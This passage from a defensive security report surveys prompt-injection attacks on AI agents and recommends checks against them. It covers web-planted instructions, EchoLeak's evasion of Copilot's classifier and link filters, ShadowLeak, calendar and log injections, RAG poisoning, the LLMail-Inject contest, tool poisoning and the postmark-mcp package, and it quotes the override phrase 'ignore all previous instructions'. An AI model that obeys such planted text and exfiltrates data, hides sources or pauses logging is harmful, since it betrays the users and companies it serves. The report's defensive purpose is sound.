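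Google's security teams ran a similar search and published the results in April 2026. They first matched common phrases, then used Google's Gemini model to check whether each passage was out of place on its page, and reviewed the results by hand. Most of the passages they found were pranks, attempts to influence search results, or efforts to keep AI systems away. A small number were meant to steal data, and the example Google shows was a website author's experiment. Google saw little use of the more advanced techniques that security researchers published in 2025.

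The malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the counts, so the increase could be ten pages or several thousand. Each edition of the archive also covers a somewhat different set of pages, which could explain part of the growth. The growth is consistent with the interest in prompt injection on criminal forums, but it is too little evidence to extrapolate from.

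Two security companies have published collections of cases from their own monitoring. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, describes thirteen cases in *Fooling AI Agents*. The most elaborate was a scam advertisement for "military glasses", on a page that contained 24 attempts to make an AI ad checker approve it. Some of the attempts used invisible text, some were in other languages, and some appeared only after the page's code had run. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attempt had worked on a real ad checker.

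Unit 42 reports that 14.2 percent of the intents it recorded were to destroy data. The nearest category in Khodayari and colleagues' collection, attempts to run commands, has 157 instances, or 1 percent. Unit 42 gives no totals and saw only what its own systems flagged, so its percentages can't describe the web as a whole.

*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, the other collection, is by Sewani, a researcher at Forcepoint, and presents ten pages found with four trigger phrases. One contained step-by-step instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment. That page's website also appears in Unit 42's list, so the two collections are not entirely independent. Another page included a request for AI assistants to provide a secret API key, which Sewani classifies as attempted theft. But the same text included an instruction not to reveal "the flag", a term for the answer in hacking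 contests, so it may have been part of a puzzle.

Sewani takes the repeated wording on different websites as a sign of organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues also found a lot of repetition, with 54 templates accounting for 95 percent of instances, but saw no evidence of coordination. Their most common template was just a request for random numbers. "Ignore all previous instructions" is now a well-known joke, so people can copy it without coordinating.

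### What the scans could not see

Common Crawl leaves out pages behind logins and pages whose owners refuse crawlers, which excludes most social media. A company's agents may spend much of their time on such pages. The archive's coverage is therefore weakest for text that strangers post on other people's websites. Khodayari and colleagues found only 1.4 percent of instances in user comments and similar contributions, and about 80 percent in material from the site's own operator. The proportions could be very different on social networks.

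A phrase search also misses wording that the searchers did not anticipate. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound, partly because it may omit disguised text and languages other than English. Some attacks do not appear in archived pages. Unit 42 mentions instructions placed after the # sign in a link, which can lead to a harmless page. A website can also recognise an agent and show it a version of the page that no archive receives.

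### Hostile instructions and notices to scrapers

Website owners also plant instructions, often to stop AI companies from collecting their text. The table shows the main aims that Khodayari and colleagues identified. One instruction can have several aims, so the rows add up to more than the total.

| Aim | Instances | Websites (hosts) | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 | Print random numbers or endless text |
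| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not train on or reuse this page |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 | Include a certain word in the reply |
| Override the task, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Ignore the request and do something else |
| Improve a reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Recommend this product or candidate |
| Extract secrets | 13 | 10 | Reveal hidden instructions or keys |

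Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive, but a blogger who tells scrapers to print nonsense is defending a website, much like one who forbids them to copy it. Most of the other aims, like disruption, would not give an attacker a foothold. Attempts to run commands, which belong to the first row, and attempts to extract secrets together account for at most 170 instances, or about 1 percent of the collection.

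For a defender, what an instruction would make the agent do matters more than why its author wrote it. An agent that obeys a request not to summarise an article leaves the employee without a summary, but if the agent sends out information from the employee's computer, the company has lost control of that information, even if the recipient meant well.

The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that a developer was using the official command-line tool of Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese cloud provider, through an AI agent. After about an hour, some requests returned errors containing long instructions for the agent. The instructions called for the computer's login name and public IP address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's task, instructions and tools.

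The developer had supplied none of it, and investigated. The responses came over a connection with a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's domain. A different program also received them, but only when its request carried the official tool's exact identifying string. This suggested that the source was the service rather than a tampered copy of the tool, though another user could not reproduce the result.

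Alibaba Cloud then confirmed that the text was a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse. It said a high rate of requests had triggered the text, which does not explain why a single request later triggered the same response. In December 2026, the company said it would no longer return such countermeasures in the form of prompts. There is no evidence that any agent sent the information.

The provider had a legitimate reason to detect abuse, and customers already trusted it with their data. But the agent's instructions and list of tools were irrelevant to the cloud requests, and they would help someone plan an attack. A valid certificate identifies the sender of a message but doesn't make the message safer to obey. The case also shows that a server can send hostile text to only one type of client, so that a web archive would never record it.

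### How often models follow the instructions

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the instructions they had found worked. They picked 100 pages with distinct instructions and asked 13 models to summarise each page. Each model received each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The researchers checked every answer by hand and found that the models followed the planted instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6 percent.

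| What the model received | Followed the instruction | Gave no usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text without markup | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the page as displayed in a browser | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML with its markup | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Most of the planted text was invisible to human visitors. HTML shows whether a passage is a comment or has a font size of zero, which suggests to a model that it isn't part of the article. Converting the page to plain text removes these signs. Small models followed 8 percent of the instructions in plain text, compared with 2.4 to 3.4 percent for the other groups.

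The rates for HTML and raw responses are low partly because some models could not process such long inputs. Excluding the failed runs raises the HTML rate only to about 1.4 percent, but that is probably still too low, because the small models that failed most often are also the easiest to steer. Comparing plain text with snapshots is fairer, since models rarely failed on either.

Models from commercial providers flagged the planted instruction in a quarter of their runs, far more often than small models did. But in six runs across all models, the model flagged the instruction and still followed it.

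These results are little evidence about footholds, because the models only wrote summaries and had no tools, so a success usually meant that a model printed nonsense. The instructions were also mostly old. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, two-thirds already carried planted instructions then, which gave AI developers plenty of time to train against them. An attacker can do better by writing for a particular type of agent. For example, the page that Zscaler tested got four of 26 models to make a payment.

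### Attacks that adapt to the agent

Syros and colleagues built MUZZLE to automate the search for attacks on browsing agents. It runs in a closed test environment with working copies of web applications. Several models work together to carry out the search in three phases.

MUZZLE first runs the target agent on a harmless task, records which parts of each page the agent pays attention to, and ranks them as places to insert a malicious instruction. It then puts a placeholder in the most promising place, runs the agent again, and uses the agent's reasoning to write an instruction that fits the task. Next, it tests the complete attack, and a separate model judges the result. If the attack fails, MUZZLE uses the record of that attempt to choose another wording or place.

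The method found 44 attacks across four web applications, with three language models and two agent designs. Three of the attacks crossed from one application to another, and one was a phishing attempt tailored to an agent. Because 44 is a count of distinct attacks rather than a success rate, it can't be compared with the 1.6 percent above. It does show that low compliance with the crude instructions now on the web doesn't guarantee low compliance with better ones.

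An attacker would need some preparation to copy this. MUZZLE's search for attacks assumes access to the traffic between a local copy of the agent and its language model. Anyone who can install the agent can get this access, and then needs only an ordinary user account to plant the finished instruction. In the earlier formula, the search raises both the fixed cost F and the success rate s. It would be worthwhile against a widely used agent but not against one that a single company built for itself.

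### A browser extension that accepted forged clicks

A browsing agent that runs as an extension also shares the browser with other extensions. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, that Manifold Security reported in July 2026. Claude for Chrome waits for the user to click before it starts one of nine built-in tasks, but it did not check whether the click came from the user. Another extension could forge the click with six lines of code and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar.

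Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, and as critical if the user had turned on "Act without asking" mode, because the reading then happened silently. The attacker needs an extension in the victim's browser, so visiting a web page is not enough. But extensions that people installed for harmless purposes have always been able to interfere with pages, and they can do much more through a signed-in agent.

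### Checks for this route

The format in which an agent reads pages is one of the few settings with a measured effect. In Khodayari and colleagues' tests, giving models a snapshot of the displayed page instead of plain text reduced compliance from 3.9 to 1.1 percent, and few runs failed. The example company can make this change in applications it builds itself, but it would have to ask the vendor to change the browsing agent.

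Removing invisible text before the model reads a page should also help, since 87 percent of the instructions in the same study were invisible to visitors. Nobody has measured the benefit, and attackers can respond by using visible text, which was already the most common form in Unit 42's collection, at 37.8 percent. Filters for known phrases could catch most of the injected instructions on the web today, because so few templates account for them, but not instructions that MUZZLE has written to suit the task.

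An agent with its own browser profile starts without the employee's saved passwords, signed-in accounts and extensions. The model is just as likely to follow a planted instruction, but an attacker can reach less through it, and no other extension can forge a click. None of the studies above measured how much this helps. The protection is weaker when a task, such as ordering from a supplier, requires an account.

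Forever's main advice for coding agents is never to start one in the Downloads folder. Developers should also check that folder and newly copied projects for AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files that nobody on the team wrote. Setting the browser to ask where to save each file would make a silent download visible. TechRadar passes on the advice that anyone who finds a hostile file should treat the login token as stolen and replace it. They should also check the agent's settings for unfamiliar servers or a changed address for the AI provider, since such changes can remain after the file that caused them is gone.

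Local developer tools need ordinary maintenance. The company should update MCP Inspector, require authentication on anything that can start other programs, and have developers close test servers when they finish. It can also keep an internal list of approved AI tools with links to the genuine installers, so that employees don't have to search for them online and risk landing on a fake download page.

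## Documents, email and other records an assistant reads

An attacker who plants instructions on a web page has to wait for an agent to open it, but anyone who knows an employee's email address can send text directly to a mailbox at a chosen company. Calendar invitations, support forms and shared documents offer much the same opportunity. The assistant then reads the attacker's text alongside contracts, invoices and private messages. The example company can give its browsing agent a separate profile with little in it, but its email assistant needs access to the mailbox to be useful.

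These attacks also depend less on the employee than ordinary phishing does, since phishing requires someone to open a message and believe it. An assistant may find a malicious message weeks after it arrives, while searching for material on another subject, even if the employee never opened it. Researchers call such attacks "zero-click", although the employee usually still has to ask the assistant a question.

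### EchoLeak

The best-documented example is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Aim Labs, a security research group, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the finders' account, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses why each safeguard failed.

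The attack began with an email that contained only text, so malware scanners had nothing to find. Microsoft also used a classifier, a program trained to recognise prompt injection, to check material before it reached the model. Aim Labs got past the classifier by never mentioning AI and phrasing the instructions as a request to the human recipient, which did not stand out among the many requests in office email.

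Next, Copilot had to retrieve the email. For each question, it searches the employee's mail, files and chats and passes only the most relevant passages to the model. An email about one subject would come up only when the employee asked about that subject, so Aim Labs wrote a long email with sections on many common workplace topics and repeated the instructions in each. Search systems often split long texts into pieces and index them separately, which gave the email many chances to match a question. Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics, though Ravia doesn't say how often.

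The model then had to follow the instructions to add the most sensitive information in its context to a web address. The attacker did not need to know what was in the company's files, because the model chose what to send. Aim Labs calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside an organisation causes a model to use data from inside it.

Finally, the attack had to send the data to the attacker's server. It could do this by adding the data to a web address, since a server receives the whole address with each request. Copilot removed external links from its answers, but the filter missed an alternative notation for them. The employee would still have had to click a link, so Aim Labs used an image, which a browser loads automatically. The browser accepted images only from approved domains, most of them Microsoft's, but one approved Teams service would fetch content from any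 address it received. The browser contacted Teams, which passed the data to the attacker's server. Aim Labs had also written in the email that its recipient should not refer to it, so Copilot did not cite it as a source.

Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, so customers did not have to do anything. Reddy and Gujral describe two changes. Copilot now removes images and links in the alternative notation from outside content before the model reads it, which takes away material the attack used to get data out. The patches also reportedly added options to keep external communications out of Copilot's context, which would block retrieval. Neither change makes the model less likely to follow instructions it does retrieve.

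Microsoft rated the severity of the EchoLeak flaw 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft found no cases of attackers exploiting it, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, where "real-world" refers to the product. Researchers carried out the attack as a demonstration, and no customer is known to have lost data.

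### Other ways out of the assistant

Ravia presents EchoLeak as a first, but Willison's blog post *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, which borrows the title of Ravia's article, describes it as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Willison calls the underlying problem the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. An email assistant has the first two by design, so vendors have mostly tried to block the third.

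When a vendor blocks one way of getting data out of an assistant, attackers and researchers can look for another. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw in which a phishing email made the assistant search the inbox and hide what it found in a link. The data leaked only if the user clicked the link, and Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. Amazon fixed a similar flaw in its Q assistant for businesses by no longer displaying links.

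ShadowLeak, found in 2025, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden text in an email told the agent to find private data and open a web address with that data in it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the request came from the AI provider's servers, so the victim's browser and the company's security software might record nothing. The provider fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there is no known campaign against real victims.

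In June 2026, Varonis, a data security company, disclosed SearchLeak, a chain of three flaws in Copilot's enterprise search. According to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, one flaw made Microsoft's Bing send requests on the attacker's behalf, much as Teams had done in EchoLeak. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports three more methods, collectively called ReLeak, that need no click.

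| Case | What the user does | How data leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot flaw, 2024 | Clicks a link in the answer | In the link's address |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Asks Copilot a question | In an image address, relayed by Teams |
| ShadowLeak, 2025 | Starts a Deep Research task | In a request from the AI provider's servers |
| SearchLeak, 2026 | Clicks a link to a Microsoft website | In a request relayed by Bing |

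### Invitations, files, tickets, logs and memory

Attackers can also extract data through a calendar instead of a web address. Miggo Security found that a calendar invitation could steer Google's Gemini assistant, according to The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026). The attacker wrote instructions in the invitation's description. When the user later asked about the day's meetings, Gemini read the description, wrote a summary of the user's private meetings into a new calendar event and gave the user a harmless answer. In many companies' configurations, the attacker could see the new event. The attack worked because a stranger can add text to a user's calendar by sending an invitation, and can also read text through that calendar. Google has since fixed the flaw.

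Shared files are dangerous because people and software trust documents from colleagues. *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026), a post by researcher Håkon Måløy on the blog En Klype Salt, is about "worming" through Word, in which planted instructions spread through documents. He and Microsoft coordinated for 144 days before he published, extending the original 90-day period twice. If instructions can spread this way, a filter on outside senders could stop the first document but not the copies, because employees would be sending those.

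Attackers can put text in a support ticket because a help desk has to accept messages from strangers. They can also use issues and comments in public code repositories, which anyone with an account can usually write. When a developer asks a coding agent to fix a reported bug, the agent is supposed to treat the report as a description of its task, so a planted request for an extra step looks much like the rest of the work. This is true even though issues and comments lack the special status of AGENTS.md files, which a website can drop into a Downloads folder.

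An attacker needs neither an email address nor an account to plant text in a log. In October 2026, Clubic published a case described by Adrien Merveille, technical director for France at the security company Check Point, in which a company's AI agents read its security logs for signs of attack. Every web request carries headers, some of which accept free text. Attackers reportedly used one to tell the agent to stop recording traffic from their IP address for ten minutes, and later told it to resume. If the story is accurate, they steered a model inside the company using only requests to its website. They also relied on the agent's permission to change what it recorded, which it didn't need for reading logs. However, Merveille's account doesn't name the victim, and Check Point sells protection for AI systems.

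Any of these attacks can last longer if the instructions reach the assistant's long-term memory, a set of notes, usually facts about the user, that the application adds to later conversations. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) mentions ZombieAgent, a variant of ShadowLeak that could save malicious instructions in ChatGPT's memory. Deleting the email that delivered the instructions would not remove them from memory.

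Companies already plant memories in AI assistants for marketing. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Thwarts AI Prompt Injection Attacks Aimed To Manipulate AI Engines* (2026) reports that Microsoft found more than 50 prompts in which 31 companies told assistants to remember a company as a trusted source or recommend it first. The prompts were in links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, so they aren't evidence that people plant memories through documents.

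### Retrieval as a filter

A planted document can't act until the assistant's search selects it. One common method converts the question Q and every stored text T into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then scores each text as

S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

where f_Q and f_T produce the embeddings and Sim measures how close they are. The search passes the k highest-scoring texts to the model.

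*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) derives two conditions for an attack on such a system to succeed. The retrieval condition is that the planted text must be among the top k texts retrieved for the chosen question, and the generation condition is that it must lead the model to the attacker's answer. These conditions can conflict because a copy of the question is easy to retrieve but contains no false answer, while a convincing false passage may not resemble the question enough to be retrieved. The attack meets both conditions by joining the question and the false passage into one text.

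The researchers planted five texts for each question in collections of 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million texts. With Google's PaLM 2 model, the system gave the false answer to 97, 99 and 91 percent of the questions, respectively. In the smallest collection, planting only copies of the question produced the false answer in 3 percent of cases, even though the search retrieved every copy. Planting only the false passages produced it in only 69 percent of cases, because the search found about half of them.

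These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models are several generations old, and the experiment favoured the attacker, who knew the exact question in advance. The attacker also planted five texts, and the system passed five to the model, so false texts could fill almost the whole context. The attacker's goal was to get a wrong answer to a factual question, which is easier than making an agent send a file.

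*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one planted text per question. Its two methods still manipulated answers on several datasets and outperformed earlier attacks. An attacker therefore doesn't need to fill the context with planted texts. A huge collection also gives little protection, because a planted text has to outrank only the few genuine texts that best match the question.

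An attacker who sends email usually can't know the exact question an employee will ask, but the email stays in the mailbox and can be retrieved for any later question. As an invented example, suppose that one question in a hundred brings up a planted email and that an employee asks ten questions a day. Over thirty working days, the assistant has about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of reading the email at least once. If the model follows the instructions in 2 percent of those readings, the attack has about a 6 percent chance (1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.02)^300) of succeeding at least once. The calculation treats each reading as independent, but a model that has ignored the email once will probably ignore it again, so the real chance of success would be lower. Removing an old email from the search index still prevents the assistant from retrieving it for later questions.

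### A public contest with layered defences

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) measured every stage of an email attack, from delivery to the assistant's action. In a public contest, 839 participants attacked a simulated email assistant. A participant wrote an email, and a simulated user then asked the assistant for a summary or for information on a topic. The attack succeeded only if the assistant received the email, the defences missed it, and the model sent a message with the right content to the right address. At the hardest level, the content had to include a profit forecast from another email.

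The participants knew how the defences worked and learned which conditions each attempt had met, but could not see the assistant's answer. They made 461,640 submissions in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025.

In the first phase, participants made about 371,000 submissions. The assistant received 362,000 of the emails, and about half of these escaped detection. The model tried to send a message in response to 7,200 of the undetected emails and got both the address and the content right in about 3,000 cases, or less than 1 percent of all submissions. Another 21,400 attacks would have worked if a defence had not caught them, so detection stopped seven out of eight otherwise successful attacks. The model tried to send a message for 19 percent of detected emails and 4 percent of undetected ones, as wording strong enough to steer a model tends to be easier to detect.

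The high retrieval rate is less informative because the assistant always received the attacker's email at two of the four levels. At the other two, participants knew the topic of the question, and their emails competed with a small set of synthetic messages.

The success rate per submission also understates the danger from a persistent attacker. The table shows the share of teams that eventually got past each defence at the hardest level when the assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

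| Defence | How it works | Teams that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | Looks for wording typical of injections | 60% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text and tells the model not to obey it | 53% |
| TaskTracker | Compares the model's internal activity before and after it reads outside text | 44% |
| LLM judge | Asks another language model whether the email is an attack | 32% |
| All combined | Requires the email to get past every defence | 17% |

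One team in six beat all the defences when they were combined. Successful teams needed an average of 89 attempts against the classifier and 506 against the LLM judge, though the number varied widely between teams. A real attacker would not get the contest's feedback on every failure, but could subscribe to the same product and practise on a private account.

The organisers strengthened the defences for the second phase and added a filter for attacks that resembled earlier ones. After that, no submission got past the combined defences when the assistant used GPT-4o-mini. The organisers changed several things at once, so nobody can tell which change helped most. The second phase also left out the two levels that required retrieval.

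Abdelnabi and colleagues later replayed the attacks on other models without adapting them. GPT-4o made the unauthorised tool call in 58 percent of cases, GPT-5 mini in 47 percent and GPT-5 in 22.8 percent. On standard tests of agents, GPT-5 had followed at most 0.2 percent of injections. Those tests rely on a few fixed templates, so a vendor's low score on them is weak evidence of how its model will handle an email that a person has written to sound like office correspondence.

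When the organisers gave GPT-4o the role of a coding agent that analysed a file of emails, 37 percent of the attacks still worked. This is only a rough guide to how often attacks planted in repository issues would work, because the agent was reading email and had a tool for sending it. The organisers also had a model write 500 new attacks based on techniques from the contest. Of these, 18 percent worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 2 percent on GPT-5.2.

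Newer models have not eliminated the problem. Clubic cites an index by Check Point's subsidiary Lakera, which sent about 3,000 malicious requests to each of 128 models. Of these requests, 8.3 percent succeeded against the best model, xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62 percent against the worst. The index covers many kinds of manipulation, so these are not success rates for planted emails.

### Few attacks or few detections

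Reports of real attacks by this route are scarce. On 7 October 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both people and AI assistants. The emails show that criminals have begun to try the method, but not that an assistant obeyed.

A related trick targets AI-based spam filters. IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks* describes phishing emails in which attackers hid long, harmless passages, in one case an entire romance novel, in type too small for people to see. They apparently hoped a filter would judge the whole message harmless. Sublime Security, an email security company, saw a few dozen distinct cases in one week in May 2026. "We did not see it work," said one of its engineers. Even if the trick worked, it would only get an ordinary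 phishing email into the inbox, and the attacker would still need to deceive the recipient.

That list is very short, even including the unverified story about the log-reading agent. Attackers may rarely use this route, or defenders may rarely notice it.

Mail is easier to search than much of the web, which favours the first explanation. Security companies scan their customers' messages in bulk, and the messages usually remain in the mailbox afterwards, so a large campaign with hidden text should leave plenty of evidence. Sublime's few dozen cases are a tiny number for email. Criminals' economic reasons for keeping to old methods also support this explanation. Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak is some evidence for it too, because the company runs both the mail service and Copilot and could look for the unusual requests through Teams. But the statement covers only that flaw, and Microsoft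 has an interest in the answer.

The attacks themselves support the second explanation. Hidden text is easy to find, but EchoLeak's email read like a request to a colleague. Even the contest's text classifiers missed 32 to 40 percent of the first-phase emails that had steered the model. ShadowLeak sent data from the provider's servers, and the Gemini attack ended with a normal answer to the user, so in either case an employee would have nothing to report. If the company later found its data for sale, investigators might not think to check which emails the assistant had read.

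Nobody has found mass campaigns, probably mainly because attackers have not been running them. Such campaigns need many messages, and one copy in the wrong mailbox can expose the whole campaign. A lack of attacks explains the absence of known espionage cases less well. A spy who wants one director's mail could send a single well-worded email, and the evidence so far gives little reason to think that anyone would notice.

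### Checks for this route

According to Ravia, no setting available to administrators could have prevented EchoLeak. The example company should therefore ask its assistant's vendor whether the company can now exclude outside email from retrieval. Excluding it prevents the attack without relying on the model's judgment, but sales staff need help with customers' messages. A compromise is to keep outside emails out of general searches and let the assistant read one only when the employee selects it. The company can also leave old messages from unknown senders out of the search index.

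Filters are more useful between the mailbox and the assistant than at the mailbox's entrance. The contest's organisers set their detectors to flag fewer than 5 percent of harmless emails, which could mean up to 500 false alarms a day for a company that receives 10,000 messages. Blocking those messages would lose the company business, but if it only hides them from the assistant, employees can still read them.

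The assistant's answers should not load images or link previews automatically, and outside links should not be clickable. The company can set this in applications it builds itself, but depends on the vendor for other applications. If an application has a list of approved domains, someone should check whether any of them fetches other addresses on request, as the Teams service did.

Blocking links would not have stopped the Gemini attack, so the assistant also needs to get the employee's approval before it sends a message, shares a file or creates an event that outsiders can see. Calendars can withhold strangers' invitations from the assistant until the employee accepts them. Some designs go further and prevent the model that reads outside text from taking any actions.

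For other records, the safeguard depends on what the agent does. An agent that reads security logs should not have permission to change or pause them. A coding agent that works on public bug reports should run without cloud keys or access to private repositories. Assistants should not save anything to memory while they process outside text, and employees should be able to see and delete what is already saved.

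The company should also obtain records of which documents the assistant retrieved for each answer and which outside addresses the assistant or its servers contacted. If another vulnerability like EchoLeak is disclosed, the company could then search these records for the attack instead of relying on the vendor's account.

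## Tools, plugins and skills that agents install

A planted email affects an assistant only if a search retrieves it, whereas the agent's software shows the model a description of each installed tool in every session. Many tools also include a program that runs on the developer's machine. An attack through a hostile tool therefore avoids several of the conditions that limit attacks through web pages or email, but someone at the example company, or one of its agents, must first choose that tool.

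### What comes with a tool

A developer adds an MCP server by making an entry in the settings of the host, the application that runs the agent. For a local server, the entry contains a command that starts a program on the developer's machine with the developer's permissions. For a remote server, it contains the address of a service on the publisher's computers. The host fetches a list of the server's tools, with a name, description and input format for each, and adds it to the model's context before the model starts work. When the model calls a tool, the host sends the call to the server and adds the result to the context.

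*Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025), a study of hosts, registries and servers, found that hosts turn the model's output into tool calls without verifying it. A server whose text misleads the model can therefore cause harm through the host's other tools as well as its own.

The agent reads a skill's main file when a task calls for it and opens further files as needed. According to The Hacker News (2026), the agent gives a skill's instructions roughly the same authority as a user's prompt. A plugin adds features to an application and may include both MCP servers and skills.

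The developer usually approves a tool once, but its publisher can change the text or the code afterwards. This leaves an attacker four options.

| Attack | Where the hostile part is | Must it mislead the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool poisoning | In the tool's description | Yes |
| Hostile code | In the program or remote service | No |
| Change after approval | In a later version of the text or code | Only if the change is in the text |
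| Hostile content through an honest tool | In data that the tool retrieves | Yes |

### Tool poisoning

In *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025), the AI security company Invariant Labs introduced the term "tool poisoning" for hostile instructions in a tool's description. The company built an MCP server with a tool that added two numbers and took a third input for a note. The tool's description told the model to read two files on the user's computer, one with credentials for other MCP servers and one with a private login key, and to put their contents in the note. When the researchers connected the server to Cursor, a popular coding agent, and asked for a sum, Cursor read the files and sent their contents to the server.

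Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog showed only a short summary and hid most of the input, including the login key. The user approved an addition and had no easy way to see what else the request contained.

In a second experiment, Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack it calls shadowing. It connected Cursor to a trustworthy server for sending email and a hostile one for adding numbers. The adding tool's description included a false claim that all email had to go to a certain address for technical reasons. Cursor then sent the user's messages to that address, even when the user had named another recipient. The agent never had to call the hostile tool, so a log of tool calls would have shown only the trusted email tool, though with the wrong address in its inputs.

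These demonstrations show how the attack works but don't measure how often it succeeds. AI Central's *The Model Context Problem* (2026) describes MCPTox, an August 2025 benchmark that tested 20 agents on 1,312 hostile cases built from 45 real MCP servers and 353 real tools. The attack succeeded more than 60 percent of the time against several models and 72.8 percent against OpenAI's o1-mini, the most vulnerable. More capable models tended to do worse, which AI Central attributes to their being better at following instructions.

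These models are all old now, so the rates are probably too high for current agents. But there is reason to expect tool poisoning to work better than malicious text on a web page. Tool descriptions are supposed to tell the model how to use a tool, so legitimate ones contain plenty of instructions. The model can't treat every instruction in a description as suspicious, so it has to judge whether each one is reasonable.

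### Honest tools that return hostile content

A tool can also deliver an attacker's text when its publisher has done nothing wrong. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) summarises three such cases from a white paper by the security company Noma.

In the ContextCrush attack, a developer asked Cursor for help with code. The agent fetched documentation through Context7, a documentation service, and the entry it received contained hidden instructions to copy local files into a GitHub issue that the attacker could read. In ForcedLeak, the attacker filled in a sales enquiry form on a company's website, which created a customer record in Salesforce. When an employee asked the Salesforce agent to process the enquiry, the agent sent out other customer data in an image address. In DockerDash, the attacker put commands in the descriptive data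 attached to a container image. When Docker's assistant inspected the image, it ran those commands on the developer's machine.

Help Net Security presents these as real incidents but doesn't name any victims. They show why reviewing a tool is not enough. Inspecting Context7's code or Salesforce's description would have revealed nothing hostile, because the attacker's text was in the data.

The danger depends on what else the agent can do. Noma found that half of the MCP servers able to communicate with the outside world also took in untrusted text and could reach sensitive data, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". An agent with several narrower servers can have the same combination, even if a reviewer had good reasons to approve each server separately.

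### Hostile code and the postmark-mcp case

Hostile code in a local server can run even if the model makes no mistake, because the host starts the server. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that the security company Ox found the standard MCP software would execute any command in a local server's settings, even one that failed to start a server. Anthropic, which created the protocol, replied that this was expected and that the user had to approve the change to the settings. Ox answered that tens of thousands of developers could not be relied on to secure their own products.

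Anthropic's position makes sense on a developer's laptop, where the setting is meant to start a program. It is weaker for a web service that lets strangers fill in the setting, because the command then runs on the service's own computers and the person who approves it may be the attacker. When the example company's developers paste a server's settings into a host, they are in effect running an unknown program.

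The first known malicious MCP server in real use was postmark-mcp. Postmark, an email-sending service for businesses, offered an official MCP server on GitHub. The security company Koi reported in September 2025 that someone had copied the official code and published it under the same name on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Fifteen versions worked as users expected, but version 1.0.16 had one extra line of code that added the publisher's address as a hidden recipient of every email the tool sent.

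The assistant called the email tool as the user asked, with the right recipient, and received confirmation that the message had been sent. No hostile content entered the model's context, so better training against prompt injection would not have helped.

The Postmark-MCP package was harmless for only two days. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September, and The Hacker News (2025) dates the hostile version to 17 September. These dates do not support Koi's account, in which users came to trust the package over months before that trust was betrayed. Users are more likely to have trusted Postmark's name than the package's own record.

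The number of victims is also uncertain. Koi estimated that the package was in use at 300 organisations and copied between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day, based on 1,500 downloads a week and a guess that a fifth of them were in active use. But one organisation can download a package many times, and some downloads come from automated systems. When Koi contacted the publisher, he deleted the package from npm without explanation. That stopped new downloads, but machines that already had the package went on copying emails.

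Users could receive the hostile version without deciding to update. Help Net Security notes that a server configured to use the "latest" version fetches new code every time the agent loads it. The publisher of a remote server can change the program directly, without users downloading anything. Five months before postmark-mcp, Invariant Labs had warned that tool descriptions could also change after approval, which it called a "rug pull". In an example on Willison's blog, a tool looks safe when the user approves it but within a week is sending API keys to an attacker.

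Attackers can insert malicious instructions into a plugin that someone else publishes. An outsider submitted a change to the public source code of Amazon Q, a coding assistant that developers add to their editor as a plugin. The change contained instructions to delete the user's files and cloud resources. It was distributed in the official plugin, so checking the publisher's identity would not have helped.

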